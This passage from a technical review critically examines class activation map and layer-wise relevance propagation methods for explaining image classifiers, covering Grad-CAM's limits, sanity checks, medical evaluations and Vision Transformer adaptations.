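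However, a map can cover the right object even when the network assigns its class a very low probability. Selvaraju's team altered the photograph imperceptibly so that VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$, yet the "boxer" map still covered the dog. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust. But the map explains only the "boxer" logit, which may have barely changed. The probabilities imply that the "airliner" logit was about 46 higher than the "boxer" logit, and a rise in the "airliner" logit alone could produce that gap.

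A map's peak value carries some information about whether the class is present in the image, but rescaling the map for display discards it. In a modified Pointing Game, Selvaraju's team drew maps for a classifier's five most likely classes and let each method reject a class if its map's peak was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and a contrastive version of excitation backprop scored 60.30%.

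They also reversed the sign of the gradients to show which regions count against a class. In the 2-by-2 example from the previous section, this gives the two bottom cells 0.5 each and the top-left cell zero. In the cat photograph, the reversed map shows regions whose removal should make the network more confident of "cat". The two maps together show much of the evidence that the ReLU removes, although positive and negative contributions within a cell still cancel.

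### Explaining a mistake

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Guided Grad-CAM maps for the predicted and correct classes of images that VGG-16 had misclassified. Some mistakes came from ambiguous ImageNet labels, and the researchers concluded that seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations. They also examined a question-answering network that correctly answered that a person was hitting a tennis ball, but the map did not highlight the ball. They inferred that its answer was a guess based on context and that the network might be risky to use in practice.

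A class activation map only partly supports these causal claims. It shows which region mattered but not which property of that region, such as its colour or shape. It also doesn't establish that the network's answer would change if the region looked different, which can be checked by covering the region and running the network again.

Selvaraju's team covered patches of 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and compared the resulting changes in the classifier's score with the maps from three methods. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. A correlation of 0.254 is too low to predict reliably from a single Grad-CAM map what covering a region would do, though the map can suggest which region to test first. Some of the disagreement between the maps and the score changes may come from the covered images, which look unlike the training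 data.

### Finding a shortcut in the training data

The best-known use of Grad-CAM to find bias comes from the same paper. Selvaraju and colleagues collected the top 250 images for "doctor" and for "nurse" from an image search engine and trained VGG-16 to distinguish them. The classifier did well on validation images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Its maps tended to highlight faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

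In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju's team added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same, then retrained the network. It then reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and in their examples the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The maps gave the researchers a good hypothesis, but a highlighted face does not show that a network is using gender. The pattern of errors and the gender counts support that conclusion, and the retraining results are consistent with it. Counting the men and women in the training set could also have exposed the problem. Maps are more useful when nobody has thought to label the relevant attribute, because they can help researchers decide what to count.

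It is harder to infer from a map that a classifier uses no shortcut. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* averaged Grad-CAM maps over two batches of 200 chest X-rays and concluded that the network generally focused on the lungs and did not use spurious cues at the image borders. However, an average can hide a cue that affects only a few images. A shortcut can also lie inside the lung area, such as a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis.

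### Object masks from image-level labels

In weakly supervised segmentation, researchers train a network to outline objects using only labels for whole images. CAMs provide a first rough guess of where the objects are. One method, "seed, expand and constrain", treats the strongest parts of the map as reliable object pixels (the seeds), expands them to a plausible size, and fits the result to visible boundaries. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps for the seeds.

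Assuming that highlighted pixels belong to the object is often good enough for a segmentation seed, but much less reliable for finding the object's full extent. In one photograph of two people, the maps covered their faces but not their clothes, and the final segmentation also contained only the faces. Selvaraju's team suggest that faces were the most discriminative part. This fits the original purpose of CAM, which Zhou and colleagues describe as showing the discriminative regions that a network uses to identify a category. A map can accurately show these regions and still be a poor segmentation mask, because a classifier can recognize people by their faces without using their clothes.

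Eshghi and colleagues describe many attempts to make the masks more complete. Some change the classifier's training, for example by erasing parts of the image. Others add object outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a separate segmentation network. Either approach can improve the masks without better explaining the original classifier, and the second adds information from another model to the map.

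### Tests with human users

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with VGG-16 and AlexNet, to test whether people could use the maps. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, the detailed product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, rather than the coarse heatmap alone.

The first experiment used PASCAL images containing exactly two object categories, with separate visualizations for each category. Forty-three workers tried to identify which category a visualization showed. The experiment covered 90 image–category pairs and four visualization methods, with nine ratings per visualization. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing between two categories would give about 50%, so Grad-CAM added useful information, but workers still often chose the wrong category.

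In the second experiment, 54 workers judged whether VGG-16 or AlexNet seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet, but the workers saw only cases in which both networks had made the same correct prediction. On a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers could therefore pick the better network without seeing it make fewer errors. However, guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, and the experiment compared only one pair of networks, so it does not show whether people would recognize better classifiers in general.

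Medical papers from 2026 have tested Grad-CAM with specialists. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, a drop from about 30 errors per 912 images to about one, and reading time fell by about 25%. The study did not include a second reading without heatmaps for comparison, so familiarity with the images could explain part of the gain.

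*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* asked raters to imagine the regions they would use for a diagnosis and estimate how much these overlapped with the Grad-CAM map. The raters reported strong agreement in 74.7% of cases and outright disagreement in 1.3%. They estimated the overlap by eye and drew no regions of their own, so the map could easily have influenced their judgement. About a quarter of their 450 comments mentioned increased confidence in difficult cases. The value of that confidence depends on how often the classifier was right in those cases.

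### Chest X-rays with expert annotations

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared maps with regions that radiologists had drawn independently. It tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and layer-wise relevance propagation, on networks trained to recognize ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference regions, and a separate group drew the same findings as a human benchmark. The study measured overlap with the reference regions as intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area), and it also measured hit rate, as in the Pointing Game.

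Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally performed best but still did worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 preprint, its overlap averaged 26.6% below the human benchmark and its hit rate 29.4% below. (Some figures differ in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that October.) The results varied greatly between findings. For lung lesions, overlap was 76.2% below the benchmark, but for atelectasis and consolidation it was significantly better than the radiologists'. The radiologists also differed from the reference regions, with a highest average overlap of 0.720.

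High classification accuracy did not guarantee good localization. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 means it ranks every positive image above every negative one. Yet the map's overlap was only 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. Localization was generally worse for small, elongated or irregular findings. Saporta's team suspect that low resolution is part of the cause, because software enlarges a 14 by 14 map to an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across.

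These scores don't show whether a poor result comes from the map or the classifier. A classifier might reach the right diagnosis from an irrelevant marker, in which case a faithful map would localize the disease poorly. It might also use the diseased area while a bad map highlights somewhere else. Saporta and colleagues call the second case a "nightmare scenario" because a hospital might reject a sound model on the basis of a bad map. Since both cases produce the same low score, they advise against using the maps to judge whether a model relies on the right part of the image. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* draws a similar practical conclusion from the study.

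Later work has reported more favourable ratings using easier criteria. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found that 95% completely or partly matched the expected abnormality. They also noticed attention to image artifacts in 9%. The review included only correctly classified images, so it provides little evidence about maps for wrong predictions. *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning*, a 2026 paper on grading knee osteoarthritis, cautions that such maps do not by themselves establish clinical correctness.

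### Randomizing the network

A map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces pictures that closely resemble some published explanations. They therefore tested whether maps change when the network's learned weights are destroyed.

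The first test replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random ones, block by block, from the output down to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each of the 17 steps. The second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which forced them to memorize images instead of learning what the images in each class have in common. A method that explains learned relations between images and classes should give different maps in both tests.

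Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed nearly the same however many layers the researchers randomized. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, and earlier theoretical work found that this partly reconstructs the input image. The failure weakens the Mechanical Turk evidence for Guided Grad-CAM, because people may find a sharp reconstruction convincing regardless of what the network learned.

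Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Measured by structural similarity, or how alike two pictures look, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. This may be partly because randomizing the layers above the last convolution doesn't change the feature maps, so Grad-CAM still combines the same shapes with new weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the randomization test, arguing that its results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both give maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. In the paper's tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave clearly different maps for a random network.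 On this evidence, the randomization test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises a different concern, that the outcome depends on how the experimenter randomizes the weights. Randomization may also make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change because of noise rather than because learned information was lost. Adebayo's team had tried two random distributions and got identical results, which partly addresses the concern about the randomization method but not the one about noise.

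Even if the randomization test works as intended, a method can pass it and still give a misleading explanation. For example, reversing the sign of all Grad-CAM weights gives a map that depends on the network just as much but highlights evidence against the class. If someone presented this map as evidence for the class, the test would not detect the error. Adebayo and colleagues offer the test as a way to rule methods out, but later papers sometimes conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between its maps before and after randomization and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

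### Highlighting regions the network cannot use

A stricter test requires a network for which part of the correct explanation is known in advance. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built one in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by preventing a classifier from using the bottom of the image.

Taimeskhanov's team trained a modified VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer produces feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the fully connected layer that follows, they kept all weights from the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training, so information from those rows could not reach the output. Convolutions carry information from lower pixels into the upper cells, so the part of the photograph that the network cannot use is smaller than nine fourteenths. By tracing these connections back to the input, the team found that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, had no influence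 on the prediction.

The network remained a realistic classifier, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5% on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction. The researchers then made two sets of 100 images. Each image showed two animals of the same class, one above the other. They made the first set by joining parts of two photographs, and the second by cropping images from an image generator so that one animal was mostly in the unusable area.

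They measured how much of a map lay there by dividing the Euclidean norm of its bottom 54 rows by the norm of the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49 on their scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The correct score is zero, and only HiResCAM achieved it. Grad-CAM fails because it uses one weight for an entire feature map. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has a 4 in both the top-left and bottom-left cells, and the next layer gives the top-left cell a weight of 2 and every other cell a weight of 0. The logit is 8, and all of it comes from the top-left cell. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0.5 and assigns 2 to both active cells. The bottom-left cell is highlighted because the feature is present there,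 although it contributes nothing to the logit. HiResCAM skips the averaging and assigns 8 to the top-left cell and 0 to the bottom-left cell.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, whose bottom weights are zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value in the unusable area is positive wherever the image isn't blank, and its lower bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of filters. The random weights are symmetric around zero, so before the ReLU a cell's value is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU removes the negative values, which makes the average positive. This is fairly weak evidence about any single network, and the experiment with trained VGG-16 is stronger.

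One reply is that few real classifiers have such a wall. More importantly, the objection does not affect Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer of networks that use average pooling followed by a linear layer, because the linear layer cannot ignore the bottom rows while using the same feature at the top. It still applies to networks without that pooling step and to maps from earlier layers.

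HiResCAM's perfect score also needs qualification, because a blank area in its map does not prove that the pixels there had no effect on the prediction. Its maps are blank in the bottom 61% of the image, but the bottom 24% is the only part the network cannot use. Pixels between these two boundaries can affect the prediction through the convolutions, and HiResCAM places their influence in the cells above them.

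## Layer-wise relevance propagation

A class activation map divides the logit among the cells of the last feature maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues down to the pixels, with each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that feed it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

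The main constraint is conservation, which requires relevance to add up to the same total at every layer:

$$S_c = \dots = \sum_n R_n^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_m R_m^{(\ell)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)} .$$

Here $R_m^{(\ell)}$ is the relevance of neuron $m$ in layer $\ell$, and layer 1 holds the pixels. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance counts as evidence against it. In one test, Bach's team trained an older, non-neural kind of classifier to detect polygons in images that could also contain circles. The heatmap was positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere.

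### Dividing one neuron's relevance

Suppose neuron $n$ receives inputs $x_m$ through weights $w_{mn}$ and has a bias $b_n$. Input $m$ contributes $z_{mn} = x_m w_{mn}$. The contributions and the bias add up to $z_n$, and a ReLU turns $z_n$ into the neuron's output $x_n$. The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_m = \sum_n \frac{z_{mn}}{z_n}\, R_n .$$

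An input usually feeds several neurons, so the sum over $n$ adds up the relevance it receives from each. The ReLU needs no separate rule because relevance passes through it unchanged.

A neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias receives contributions of 3 and −2, so its output is 1. If its relevance is also 1, the basic rule assigns a relevance of 3 to the first input and −2 to the second. From these scores, a user can see that the first input raised the output by 3 and the second cancelled two thirds of that increase.

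The positive-only rule, also known as the z-plus rule, ignores negative contributions:

$$R_m = \sum_n \frac{x_m w_{mn}^+}{\sum_{m'} x_{m'} w_{m'n}^+}\, R_n , \qquad w^+ = \max(0, w).$$

It assigns 1 to the first input and 0 to the second. This shows the user which input supported the output, but not that the other counted against it, because an input with a weight of zero would also get 0. Both rules conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer either. Dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which gives 0.6 and 0.4, would also conserve it. Bach and colleagues use a rule of this kind as a counterexample, because it makes an input that lowered the score appear to support it.

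On ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to the gradient-times-input method from the first section. Suppose every neuron $n$ in one layer has relevance $x_n g_n$, where $g_n$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to $x_n$. An active neuron has $x_n = z_n$, so $R_n / z_n = g_n$, and the rule gives neuron $m$ in the layer below the relevance $R_m = x_m \sum_n w_{mn} g_n$, where the sum is over active neurons. This sum is the gradient of the logit with respect to $x_m$, so the relation also holds in the layer below. It holds at the output, where the relevance is the logit and the gradient is 1, so it holds in every layer.

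The basic rule has a problem when $z_n$ is small. Change the second weight to −1.45, so that the contributions are 3 and −2.9 and the output is 0.1. If later layers amplify this output tenfold, the neuron's relevance is 1, and the basic rule assigns 30 and −29. The epsilon rule limits such values by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_m = \sum_n \frac{z_{mn}}{z_n + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_n)}\, R_n .$$

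With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inputs get relevances of 15 and −14.5, which add up to 0.5 because the stabilizer absorbs the other half. A very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs nearly all of the relevance.

Biases also absorb relevance. If the original neuron had a bias of 1, its output would be 2, but the basic rule would still assign 3 and −2 to the inputs. These total 1, and the bias absorbs the other 1. If the bias is negative, the inputs receive more relevance than the neuron had.

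Several rules are compromises between the basic and positive-only rules. Bach and colleagues propose an alpha-beta rule, which divides positive and negative contributions separately and multiplies the two groups by factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1. Later papers often reverse the sign of $\beta$. The gamma rule adds $\gamma w^+$ to every weight before dividing. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) write that the map is noisy at the pixel level when $\gamma = 0$, and that larger values make it cleaner but favour positive evidence.

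| Rule, for a neuron with relevance 1 | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gamma, with $\gamma = 1$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutions. An LRP heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it.

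*Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić et al., 2024) shows that the positive-only rule can give the same explanation for networks that weight their inputs differently. It compares two small networks, each with two inputs of 1, two hidden neurons with outputs of 1, and a final output of 2. In the first, the hidden neurons compute $2x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_2 - x_1$. In the second, $6x_2 - 5x_1$ replaces $2x_2 - x_1$. The positive-only rule divides the relevance equally between the inputs in both networks. The basic rule also divides it equally in the first network, but in the second it assigns −3 to $x_1$ and 5 to $x_2$.

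The negative sign is informative, since setting the first input of the second network to zero raises the output from 2 to 6. However, setting the second input to zero leaves the output at 2, even though that input has a relevance of 5, because one hidden neuron falls to zero while the other rises to 2. So even signed relevance does not predict the effect of removing an input.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

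Bach and colleagues chose their rules mostly by judgement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a mathematical reason to prefer some of them. They begin with a root point $\tilde x$, an input at which a function's output is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around it gives

$$f(x) \approx \sum_m \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_m}\right|_{\tilde x} (x_m - \tilde x_m),$$

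and each term of the sum is the relevance of one input. A good root point for a whole network is hard to find, so deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to one neuron at a time.

For the neuron with inputs 1 and 2, one root point sets both inputs to zero. The inputs differ from this root by 1 and 2. Multiplying these differences by the gradients, 3 and −1, gives relevances of 3 and −2, as under the basic rule. Montavon and colleagues get the positive-only rule by lowering only the inputs with positive weights. If the first input falls from 1 to 2/3 and the second stays at 2, the output is $3 \cdot \tfrac23 - 2 = 0$. Only the first input has changed, by 1/3, so its relevance is $3 \cdot \tfrac13 = 1$ and the second input's relevance is 0.

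A root of this second kind always exists if the inputs are not negative, which a preceding ReLU guarantees, and the bias is not positive. The neuron cannot activate once all its positively weighted inputs are zero. The rule also never produces negative relevance if the starting relevance is positive. Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap "consistent" if it is conservative and has no negative values. The absence of negative values suits their view of the score as the amount of some object in the image, where zero means the object is absent, but it is a reason to choose a different rule for someone who wants to see evidence against a class.

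Real networks don't meet all these conditions. Pixel values can be negative after normalization, so Montavon's team used a separate rule for the first layer. They also assigned positive biases a share of the relevance, as if they were extra neurons, and had to treat part of the relevance from above as constant, although it depends weakly on the activations below. In a visual comparison, their heatmaps looked similar across networks without tuning, whereas the best settings for the alpha-beta rule varied. But they found the older LRP heatmaps sharper and less likely to mark irrelevant parts of the image.

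Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory gives much less support than its users have claimed. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and the Taylor expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. The usual rules don't enforce this. In tests on a small network, they found a substantial number of inputs whose root points lay outside the input's region.

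They also prove that deep Taylor decomposition can justify any explanation, with a suitable choice of root points, if those points may vary with a layer's input. If the root points stay fixed under small changes of that input, the result is much like gradient times input. Even in the worked neuron, two root points gave different answers, and the expansion gave no reason to prefer either. Deep Taylor decomposition helps show what the positive-only rule assumes, but it doesn't establish that the rule's heatmaps are correct.

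### Choosing the starting relevance

LRP usually starts with the logit of one class and zero for all the others. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* specifies removing any final softmax layer first. LRP can also start from other quantities. Nishankar and colleagues use the similarity between a network's internal representations of two versions of the same image, which requires no class.

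A common alternative is to start with a one-hot vector, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. All the rules above multiply the incoming relevance by fixed factors, so this divides the whole map by the logit. Dividing by a positive logit only rescales the map, but under the basic rule, dividing by a negative logit also reverses every sign, so evidence for the class appears as evidence against it. Programs that compute relevance as gradient times activation also begin with a 1, but that 1 is the gradient at the output, and the starting relevance is still the logit.

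Under the positive-only rule, the starting class can have surprisingly little effect on the heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf summarize earlier work which found that some such heatmaps hardly change when the user picks a different class or randomizes the last layer. The cause is repeated averaging. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the one directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, then after four layers the left neuron has 0.5008 and the right one 0.4992. If it all starts on the right, these values are swapped, so two classes that start with no relevance in common end up with nearly identical heatmaps.

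Later research has disputed how much this problem affects deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce one defence of the method and concluded that explanation quality is very hard to evaluate by experiment.

Contrasting the classes can recover some of the difference. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes contrastive LRP, which starts with the logit $S_c$ for the chosen class and $-S_c/(N-1)$ for each of the other $N-1$ classes. In the two-neuron example, starting with 1 on the left and −1 on the right gives 0.0016 and −0.0016 after four layers. The shared part cancels, and rescaling makes the small remainder visible. However, the starting relevance adds up to zero, so the heatmap no longer divides up the logit.

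Contrastive LRP cannot recover evidence that the propagation rule discards. In the earlier Finer-CAM example, the "dog" and "wolf" classes differed only in a negative weight, so contrastive LRP would give a blank map under the positive-only rule. The basic rule, started from the difference between the two logits, would give the Finer-CAM map divided by the number of positions.

### A class activation map as LRP stopped early

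CAM and LRP look like unrelated methods, but on the networks for which Zhou and colleagues designed CAM, they agree exactly at the last feature maps. Take a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer without a bias, so that $S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k$, and start with the logit as relevance. At the linear layer, the basic rule gives the mean of feature map $k$

$$R_{F_k} = \frac{w^c_k F_k}{S_c}\, S_c = w^c_k F_k .$$

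Average pooling is also a linear operation, in which each of the $Z$ cells has a weight of $1/Z$. The basic rule therefore gives the cell at position $(i,j)$ of that feature map

$$R^k_{ij} = \frac{A^k_{ij}/Z}{F_k}\; w^c_k F_k = \frac{w^c_k A^k_{ij}}{Z} .$$

Adding up the feature maps at each position gives

$$\sum_k R^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{M_c(i,j)}{Z} ,$$

which is the signed class activation map divided by the number of positions. Its cells add up to the logit, as conservation requires. A CAM is therefore what LRP produces if it stops two steps below the output.

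Propagation can continue from there to the pixels, but this requires the separate values $R^k_{ij}$, before they are summed over feature maps. Two cells can have the same CAM value because of different features, and those features may depend on different pixels. Anyone who has only the finished heatmap must first decide how to divide each cell's value among the feature maps.

Propagating relevance back to the pixels also removes a limitation of HiResCAM in the experiment with the blocked image rows. LRP can pass relevance from the upper cells to pixels that influenced the prediction but were blank in HiResCAM's map. It cannot pass any to the rows that had no influence, because no active path connects them to the output.

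The exact match between CAM and LRP depends on the rule and on the layers near the output:

- A bias in the final layer leaves the map unchanged if the rule counts the bias in the denominator, but the cells then add up to the logit minus the bias. Spreading the bias over the cells changes the map.
- The epsilon rule shrinks weak feature maps more than strong ones at the pooling step, so it changes their relative weights.
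- The positive-only rule drops feature maps with negative weights. If the logit is positive, the result is the LayerCAM map up to a constant.
- Max pooling passes a feature map's relevance only to the cell with the highest value, if the rule follows the forward calculation.
- When several fully connected ReLU layers follow the convolutions, the basic rule gives each cell its activation times its gradient. This is the HiResCAM map, which can differ from Grad-CAM's.

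The ReLU that most CAM software applies also breaks conservation. In the 2-by-2 example, propagation from the displayed map would distribute twice the logit.

### Relevance-CAM

Lee and colleagues combined the methods in the opposite direction, using LRP to set the weights of class activation maps in earlier layers. They attribute Grad-CAM's poor maps in those layers to shattered gradients, meaning that gradients in deep networks tend to become noisy and change sharply between nearby inputs.

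Relevance-CAM starts with the contrastive relevance described above and propagates it down to a chosen layer with the positive-only rule. It then adds up the relevance within each feature map and uses the total as that map's weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} R^k_{ij}, \qquad L^c = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k .$$

The method takes one forward and one backward pass. The relevances may decompose the score, but the resulting map does not. On a pooled network, the basic rule started from the logit would give $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k F_k$, the same weight as Ablation-CAM, and so would also count magnitude twice. The basic rule would also reintroduce the gradients that Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid, so any resistance to noise has to come largely from the positive-only rule.

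They tested the method on random samples of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using only those the networks classified correctly. In one test, they kept the half of the pixels with the highest values in each map and measured the average percentage drop in the classifier's confidence. In another, they measured the overlap (intersection over union) between the map and the object's bounding box. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, where layer 1 is nearest the input and layer 4 is the last.

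| Method | Overlap, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Confidence drop, layer 2 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 74.91% | 23.13% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 71.15% | 22.03% |
| Score-CAM | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 56.59% | 21.89% |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 39.02% | 21.53% |

The four methods performed almost equally at the last layer, but Relevance-CAM was clearly better than the other three in earlier layers. On VGG-16, its advantage was smaller. At an intermediate layer, the confidence drop was 72.25% for Relevance-CAM, 76.11% for Score-CAM and 85.43% for Grad-CAM, so none of the maps preserved much of the information needed for classification. At the last layer, Score-CAM did slightly better than Relevance-CAM (21.22% against 22.42%).

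These were good results for 2021, but they cover only convolutional networks and three competing CAM methods. Score-CAM, which uses no gradients, also beat Grad-CAM in the earlier layers, which fits the explanation that noisy gradients were the problem. Lee and colleagues also randomized ResNet-50's weights from the output downward, and their example map for layer 2 broke up. This is some reassurance about the positive-only rule, though the contrastive start may partly explain the result.

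In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separated the two animals even at layer 1. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that shallow layers extract class-specific information. They argue that LRP supplies only one weight per feature map, so the outlines must come from the shallow layer. That is correct, but a feature map that responds to stripes would outline the zebra in this photograph and a striped shirt in another. The later layers connect the stripes with the class "zebra" through the weights.

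## Class activation maps on Vision Transformers

The methods described so far combine feature maps, but a Vision Transformer produces tokens. The patch tokens are easy to rearrange into the format of feature maps. Choosing which layer to take them from is harder, because in many Vision Transformers the patch tokens from the last block don't affect the logit.

### Turning tokens into feature maps

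From the output of a ViT-Base block, the software drops the class token, which has no place in the image, and arranges the 196 patch tokens on the 14 by 14 patch grid, row by row. With $T_{n,k}$ for the $k$-th number of patch token $n$, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ gets

$$A^k_{ij} = T_{n,k}, \qquad n = 14(i-1) + j .$$

This gives 768 grids, one for each position in the token vector, which Grad-CAM weights and adds up as if they were feature maps.

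The result looks like an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, but it is computed from token entries rather than convolutional feature maps. Convolutional feature maps usually have no negative values, but token entries can be negative, and a negative entry with a negative weight makes a cell brighter. Grad-CAM also assumes that each feature map responds to its own visual pattern, but the Transformer's design does not ensure this for a single position in the token vector. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, add that the reshaping is only for display and does not imply that the model represents space as a grid.

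A review of 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to Vision Transformers found that most do not fully describe how they adapted the method. The values used to compute the heatmap can be taken from at least six places in a single Transformer block, and the choice can change the heatmap or leave it blank.

### Why the last patch tokens have zero gradient

In the standard Vision Transformer, the final linear layer uses only the class token, $z_L^{0}$:

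$$S_c = w^c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_L^{0}) + b_c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_L^{n}} = 0 \quad\text{for every patch } n .$$

Leaving LayerNorm aside, suppose the four patch tokens are (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2), as in the earlier 2-by-2 example. Suppose also that the class token is (1, 1) and the weights for "dog" are 2 and −1. The logit is computed from the class token alone, so it is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and it stays 1 even if the 4 in the first patch token rises to 100. The logit's gradient with respect to every patch token is therefore zero, so Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight of zero and the heatmap is blank.

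Including the class token when averaging the gradients would hide the problem. The class token's gradient is not zero, so the weights would no longer be zero, and Grad-CAM would produce a heatmap from patch tokens that had no influence on the logit.

The gradients for patch tokens are already zero before the end of the last block. Only attention moves information between tokens, so after the last attention step nothing in a patch token can reach the class token. Wall and colleagues list the outputs of the attention heads and of the feed-forward layer among the possible sources for a heatmap. These work in earlier blocks, but in the last block of a class-token model their patch entries also have zero gradient.

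The last usable layer is therefore the input to the final attention step, just after the block's first LayerNorm. There, a patch token can still affect the class token through its key, which influences how much attention the patch gets, and its value, which carries its content. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses this layer for ViT-B/16, a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, and it is also the standard choice in the widely used pytorch-grad-cam library.

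At a usable layer, how the class token is treated seems to matter little. *LeGrad* (2024) compared Grad-CAM on a ViT-Base with and without the class token's gradient and found that including it improved results only marginally.

### Models that average their patch tokens

Some Vision Transformers have no class token and average the patch tokens instead, as one of the variants in the original paper did. If the model normalizes each of the $N$ patch tokens before averaging, the CAM derivation holds exactly for the normalized tokens:

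$$S_c - b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \underbrace{w^c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_L^{n})}_{M_c(n)} .$$

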